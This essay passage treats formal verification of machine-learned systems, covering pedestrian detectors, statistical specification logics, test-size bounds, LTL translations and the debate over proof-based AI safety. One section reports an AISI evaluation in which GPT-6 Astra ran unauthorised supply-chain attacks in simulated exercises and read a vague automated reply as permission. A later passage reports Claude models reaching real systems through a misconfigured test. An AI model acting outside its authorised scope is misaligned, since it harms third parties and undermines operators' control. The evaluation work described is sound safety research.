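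The pedestrian hasn't gone away, however. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the verification task as

$$E, M \models P,$$

where $M$ is the system, $P$ is the property and $E$ is a description of the environment. If the car steers by camera, $E$ has to include which images the camera can produce when someone is standing 22 metres ahead. This is the missing definition again, now among the premises. An engineer can fill the gap with a graphics program that turns a description of a scene into an image. The specification is then exact, but it is about computer-generated people.

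$E$ also has to restrict how people move. If they can do anything, someone can always run at the side of a moving car, and no car satisfies the formula. Seshia and colleagues expect such permissive environment models to produce too many false alarms to be useful. They propose that engineers look for assumptions that are enough to prove the property and that the car can check as it drives, such as "nobody steps out within 22 metres of a car travelling at 50 km/h". Weaker assumptions are better because they hold more often, but engineers may have to accept stronger ones than the proof requires, because the car needs to check them quickly and its driver may need to understand them.

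### "Never" and "in at most 1% of cases"

A realistic specification for a pedestrian detector allows some errors, for example by requiring that it miss at most 1% of pedestrians. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) develops a logic for such requirements. It resembles the logic of the robot's knowledge, except that each possible world is a dataset. The formula $\mathbb{P}_I\,\psi$ is true in a dataset if the proportion of its entries that satisfy $\psi$ lies in the range $I$. The formula $\psi \supset \varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ holds when we keep only the entries that satisfy $\psi$.

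Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, 200 of them with a pedestrian, and the detector misses 6 of the 200. Compare two formulas:

$$\mathbb{P}_{[0,\,0.01]}\,(\mathit{pedestrian} \wedge \neg\mathit{detected})$$
$$\mathit{pedestrian} \supset \mathbb{P}_{[0,\,0.01]}\,\neg\mathit{detected}$$

The claim that the detector misses a pedestrian in under 1% of images is true, because 6 out of 1,000 images is 0.6%. The claim that it misses under 1% of pedestrians is false, because 6 out of 200 pedestrians is 3%. A developer could truthfully make the first claim about a detector that overlooks one pedestrian in 33.

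Kawamoto's logic also has a knowledge operator, $K$, which requires a formula to hold in every dataset related to the present one by a chosen relation. If the relation links datasets whose images differ only slightly, $K$ can express that a miss rate stays low under small disturbances. The logic doesn't supply the meaning of *pedestrian*. Kawamoto acknowledges that in image recognition some basic statements, such as "this image shows a panda", have no mathematical definition and need experiments. In practice, people label the images by looking at them.

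A program can check a formula without $K$ against a finite dataset by going through the entries once, which is deduction. But the developer wants to know about pedestrians the car will meet next year, who aren't in the dataset.

Statistics can bridge part of the gap. Suppose the detector misses each pedestrian with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets through $n$ pedestrians without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. Set this equal to 5% and solve for $p$:

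$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. So if a detector finds all of 300 randomly chosen pedestrians, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. If it missed one, we would need about 473 pedestrians in total to support the same claim. To show that the miss rate is below one in a million, we would need three million pedestrians without a miss, and we would have to start counting again after retraining the detector.

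"95% confident" means that if the true rate is above the bound, a clean record this long occurs less than 5% of the time. To say that the rate is probably below 1%, we also need to weight the possible rates before the test, as Carnap did. His weights in effect treat all rates as equally plausible at the start. After 300 clean trials, they give a 4.9% probability that the rate is above 1%, so the two readings nearly agree here.

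One miss refutes "the detector never misses a pedestrian", and no number of successes proves it. No single miss refutes "it misses at most 1%", but a finite test can give that claim measurable support. The weaker claim also permits failures that few people would accept. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses all of them and nobody else. Its miss rate is 0.2%, well within the limit. To exclude this, someone has to think of wheelchairs and add

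$$\mathit{wheelchair} \supset \mathbb{P}_{[0,\,0.01]}\,\neg\mathit{detected}.$$

Testing that formula takes about 300 wheelchair users, and in a random sample of pedestrians we would need 150,000 people to find so many.

The bound also assumes that next year's pedestrians come from the same distribution as the test. A record from July doesn't cover people in winter coats with their hoods up. In the survey, Seshia and colleagues treat such assumptions as specifications too, and suggest writing them in probabilistic programming languages, in which a short program generates random scenes. An engineer can then read what the distribution contains, but still has to check empirically whether real streets resemble it.

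### Testing a language model for acts outside its authority

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government, announced the results of a test of GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed the model in simulated computer-security exercises, told it which networks it was authorised to work on, and recorded whether it acted against anything else. Other language models simulated every system it dealt with, so it could do no real harm. The researchers ran the test with OpenAI's safeguards against this kind of activity off to see what the model itself would do.

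In LTL, the requirement that the model never acts outside its authorised scope is written $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{outside}$. This is a safety property, so a single run that violates it refutes it for the conditions of the test. Astra committed the most serious kind of unauthorised act in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, two earlier OpenAI models.

These percentages need more careful interpretation than the refutation does. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, with guidance on which situations were likely to elicit the behaviour, and the researchers ran each scenario five times. So 29% is a rate for scenarios of this kind, not the chance of such an act in an ordinary working session. The five runs of each scenario are also not independent trials. The zero for GPT-5.5 comes from a smaller set of scenarios. Even 50 independent runs without a failure would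 leave a rate of up to 6% plausible, which is about the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of the failure may have come from the specification. The original instructions listed the networks in scope and did not mention anything else. For ten scenarios that had often produced the behaviour in early testing, Souly and colleagues added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." This is a closed-world rule of the sort Vassev wanted to avoid in systems that learn, but for permissions it is what most people would want. The number of runs with unauthorised acts fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49, and a gap in the wording cannot explain those four. If the 49 runs were independent, true rates from about 2% to 20% would fit the result, but the runs came from only ten scenarios, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

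The requirement could be weakened to "never act outside the scope without permission", but then someone has to define permission. With the original wording of the ten scenarios, Astra asked its operator for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, telling it to use its best judgement and proceed. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, though most people would say it wasn't. A formula containing the word *permitted* therefore depends on a reliable way to decide when the word applies. In this test, language models graded the runs, using detailed instructions that the researchers refined and checked against their own reading. These graders have the same role as the human labellers in the pedestrian case, but their judgement is itself partly learned.

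Souly and colleagues think some of the model's behaviour may also be due to its noticing signs of a simulation, but they still find the behaviour concerning. The test's design drew on recent incidents, so it looked for a failure that people already knew about. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the institute considers how to spot failures that earlier models haven't shown to be an urgent and open question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

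### Learning the specification too

If people can't write the specification, a program may be able to infer it from examples of good behaviour. Seshia and colleagues recommend this approach, called specification mining, for learned components. They think an exact specification is unnecessary for these components, and that a "likely" one could be enough for testing.

As with the robot's logs, the smallest temporal formula that fits the recordings may fit only by coincidence. Suppose the careful drivers in a town all slowed down for people on crossings and stayed below 50 km/h, while the bad drivers all went above 50. The formula "the speed is always below 50 km/h" then fits every recording, though it permits driving over an occupied crossing at 45 km/h.

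Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what people do, assuming that they are trying to get a high reward. Seshia and colleagues point out that its accuracy depends on the features a designer chose by hand, as well as on the data. If the features are speed, lane position and distance to the next crossing, no reward function built from them can distinguish a driver who brakes for people from one who brakes at every crossing.

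Learners usually train on numerical rewards, while verifiers check formulas that are true or false, and this mismatch is itself a problem. Seshia and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, a logic that gives each formula a numerical value. For the braking formula with $\Delta = 1$, the value of a run could be the smallest distance from any obstacle while the car is moving, minus 1. A run where that distance is 1.4 metres gets 0.4, and one where it is 0.7 metres gets −0.3. The learner can then try to raise the value, and the formula is true whenever the value is positive. This makes a given requirement easier to train on, but it doesn't help anyone find the requirement.

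A language model can also write the specification from an ordinary sentence. Take "stop for people at crossings". One translation is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{waiting} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{stopped}),$$

which a car satisfies if it drives straight over the crossing and stops at home an hour later. Another is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{waiting} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{on\_crossing}),$$

which a car violates if it is already halfway across when someone walks up to the kerb. A third translation forbids the car only to enter the crossing while someone is waiting:

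$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\mathit{waiting} \wedge \neg\mathit{on\_crossing}) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\mathit{on\_crossing}\big)$$

This is closer to what the speaker probably meant, but a car can't satisfy it if someone arrives when the car is one metre away at full speed. Some of the program proofs that Bursuc and colleagues inspected also depended on mistakes like these.

A developer can show the speaker some sample runs and ask which ones are acceptable. Each verdict rules out some translations, but any finite number of verdicts leaves translations that disagree about the remaining runs, just as the four parcels left sixteen rules. The chosen formula is therefore an inductive hypothesis about what the speaker wants, and proving that the car satisfies the formula doesn't make that hypothesis more likely to be right.

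The danger is greater if the specification and the system are both learned from the same data. If a collection of photographs shows no wheelchair users, a detector trained on it may overlook them, and a specification mined from the same photographs may not require anything about them. The verifier then correctly reports that the detector meets the specification. An error in the data is more likely to show up if the specification comes from somewhere else, such as the laws of braking or a person who has thought about who uses the road.

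### Can proofs make advanced AI safe?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have argued for basing the safety of advanced AI on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and others, sets out a general scheme for this with three parts: a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. This is the scheme $E, M \models P$, where $E$ now covers much more than the surroundings of a car.

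Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticised the proposals in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintained Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on randomly chosen inputs, and he considers verification valuable as one method among several. But he thinks a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why one would or wouldn't expect it to.

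Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he says the proof would also require quantum chemistry.

Andrew Dickson raised a similar objection in an August 2024 post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson thinks that even if they did, it would be very hard to get data on initial conditions accurate enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have known about for decades.

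A defender of the scheme can partly answer this by pointing out that an inaccurate world model can still support a safety proof, as long as it includes everything that can really happen. For example, to prove that a robot will stay out of a stairwell, we need only an upper bound on its speed and a lower bound on its braking. However, such a cautious model may rule out harmless actions.

A cautious model is too restrictive for DNA. Nobody has a simple limit on what an unfamiliar sequence might do in a human body, so the model would have to treat nearly all new sequences as dangerous. The machine could provably refuse everything outside an approved list, but then it couldn't make a new medicine. It could instead provably refuse every sequence on a list of known dangers, which is a sensible and exact requirement but covers only the dangers someone has listed. The critics seem to me clearly right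 here, because a better theorem prover won't supply the missing knowledge of biology.

Supporters of the scheme also hope that AI will write formally verified tools and software for people to use. Hatfield-Dodds is broadly in favour of this but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general AI. He doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks a world with only tools would be unstable, because someone will turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, having it express the answer as commands for a robot, and running the process in a loop.

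In his reply, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious difficulties. But over the next decade he expects much more powerful adversaries, which makes strong guarantees more valuable, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics, which should make proofs easier to produce.

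The program proofs that language models wrote in 2025 and 2026 support the claim about mathematical ability. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't resolve Dickson's objection, which concerns their premises. Delgrange's research agenda does more to address it, because its verifier would not certify a route where the agent's world model lacks data.

The scheme looks most promising where an AI's effects pass through a narrow channel that people built. Engineers can state "The program sends no message to any address outside this list" exactly for a given network, without a theory of harm. After the Astra test, Souly and colleagues called sandboxing (confining a program to an isolated environment) and monitoring increasingly critical. But the isolation has to exist in the real network as well as in the formal model of it. Help Net Security reports that in 2026 Claude models from the AI company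 Anthropic got into three organisations' systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. A proof about the network the testers intended to build would not have covered the one they were using.
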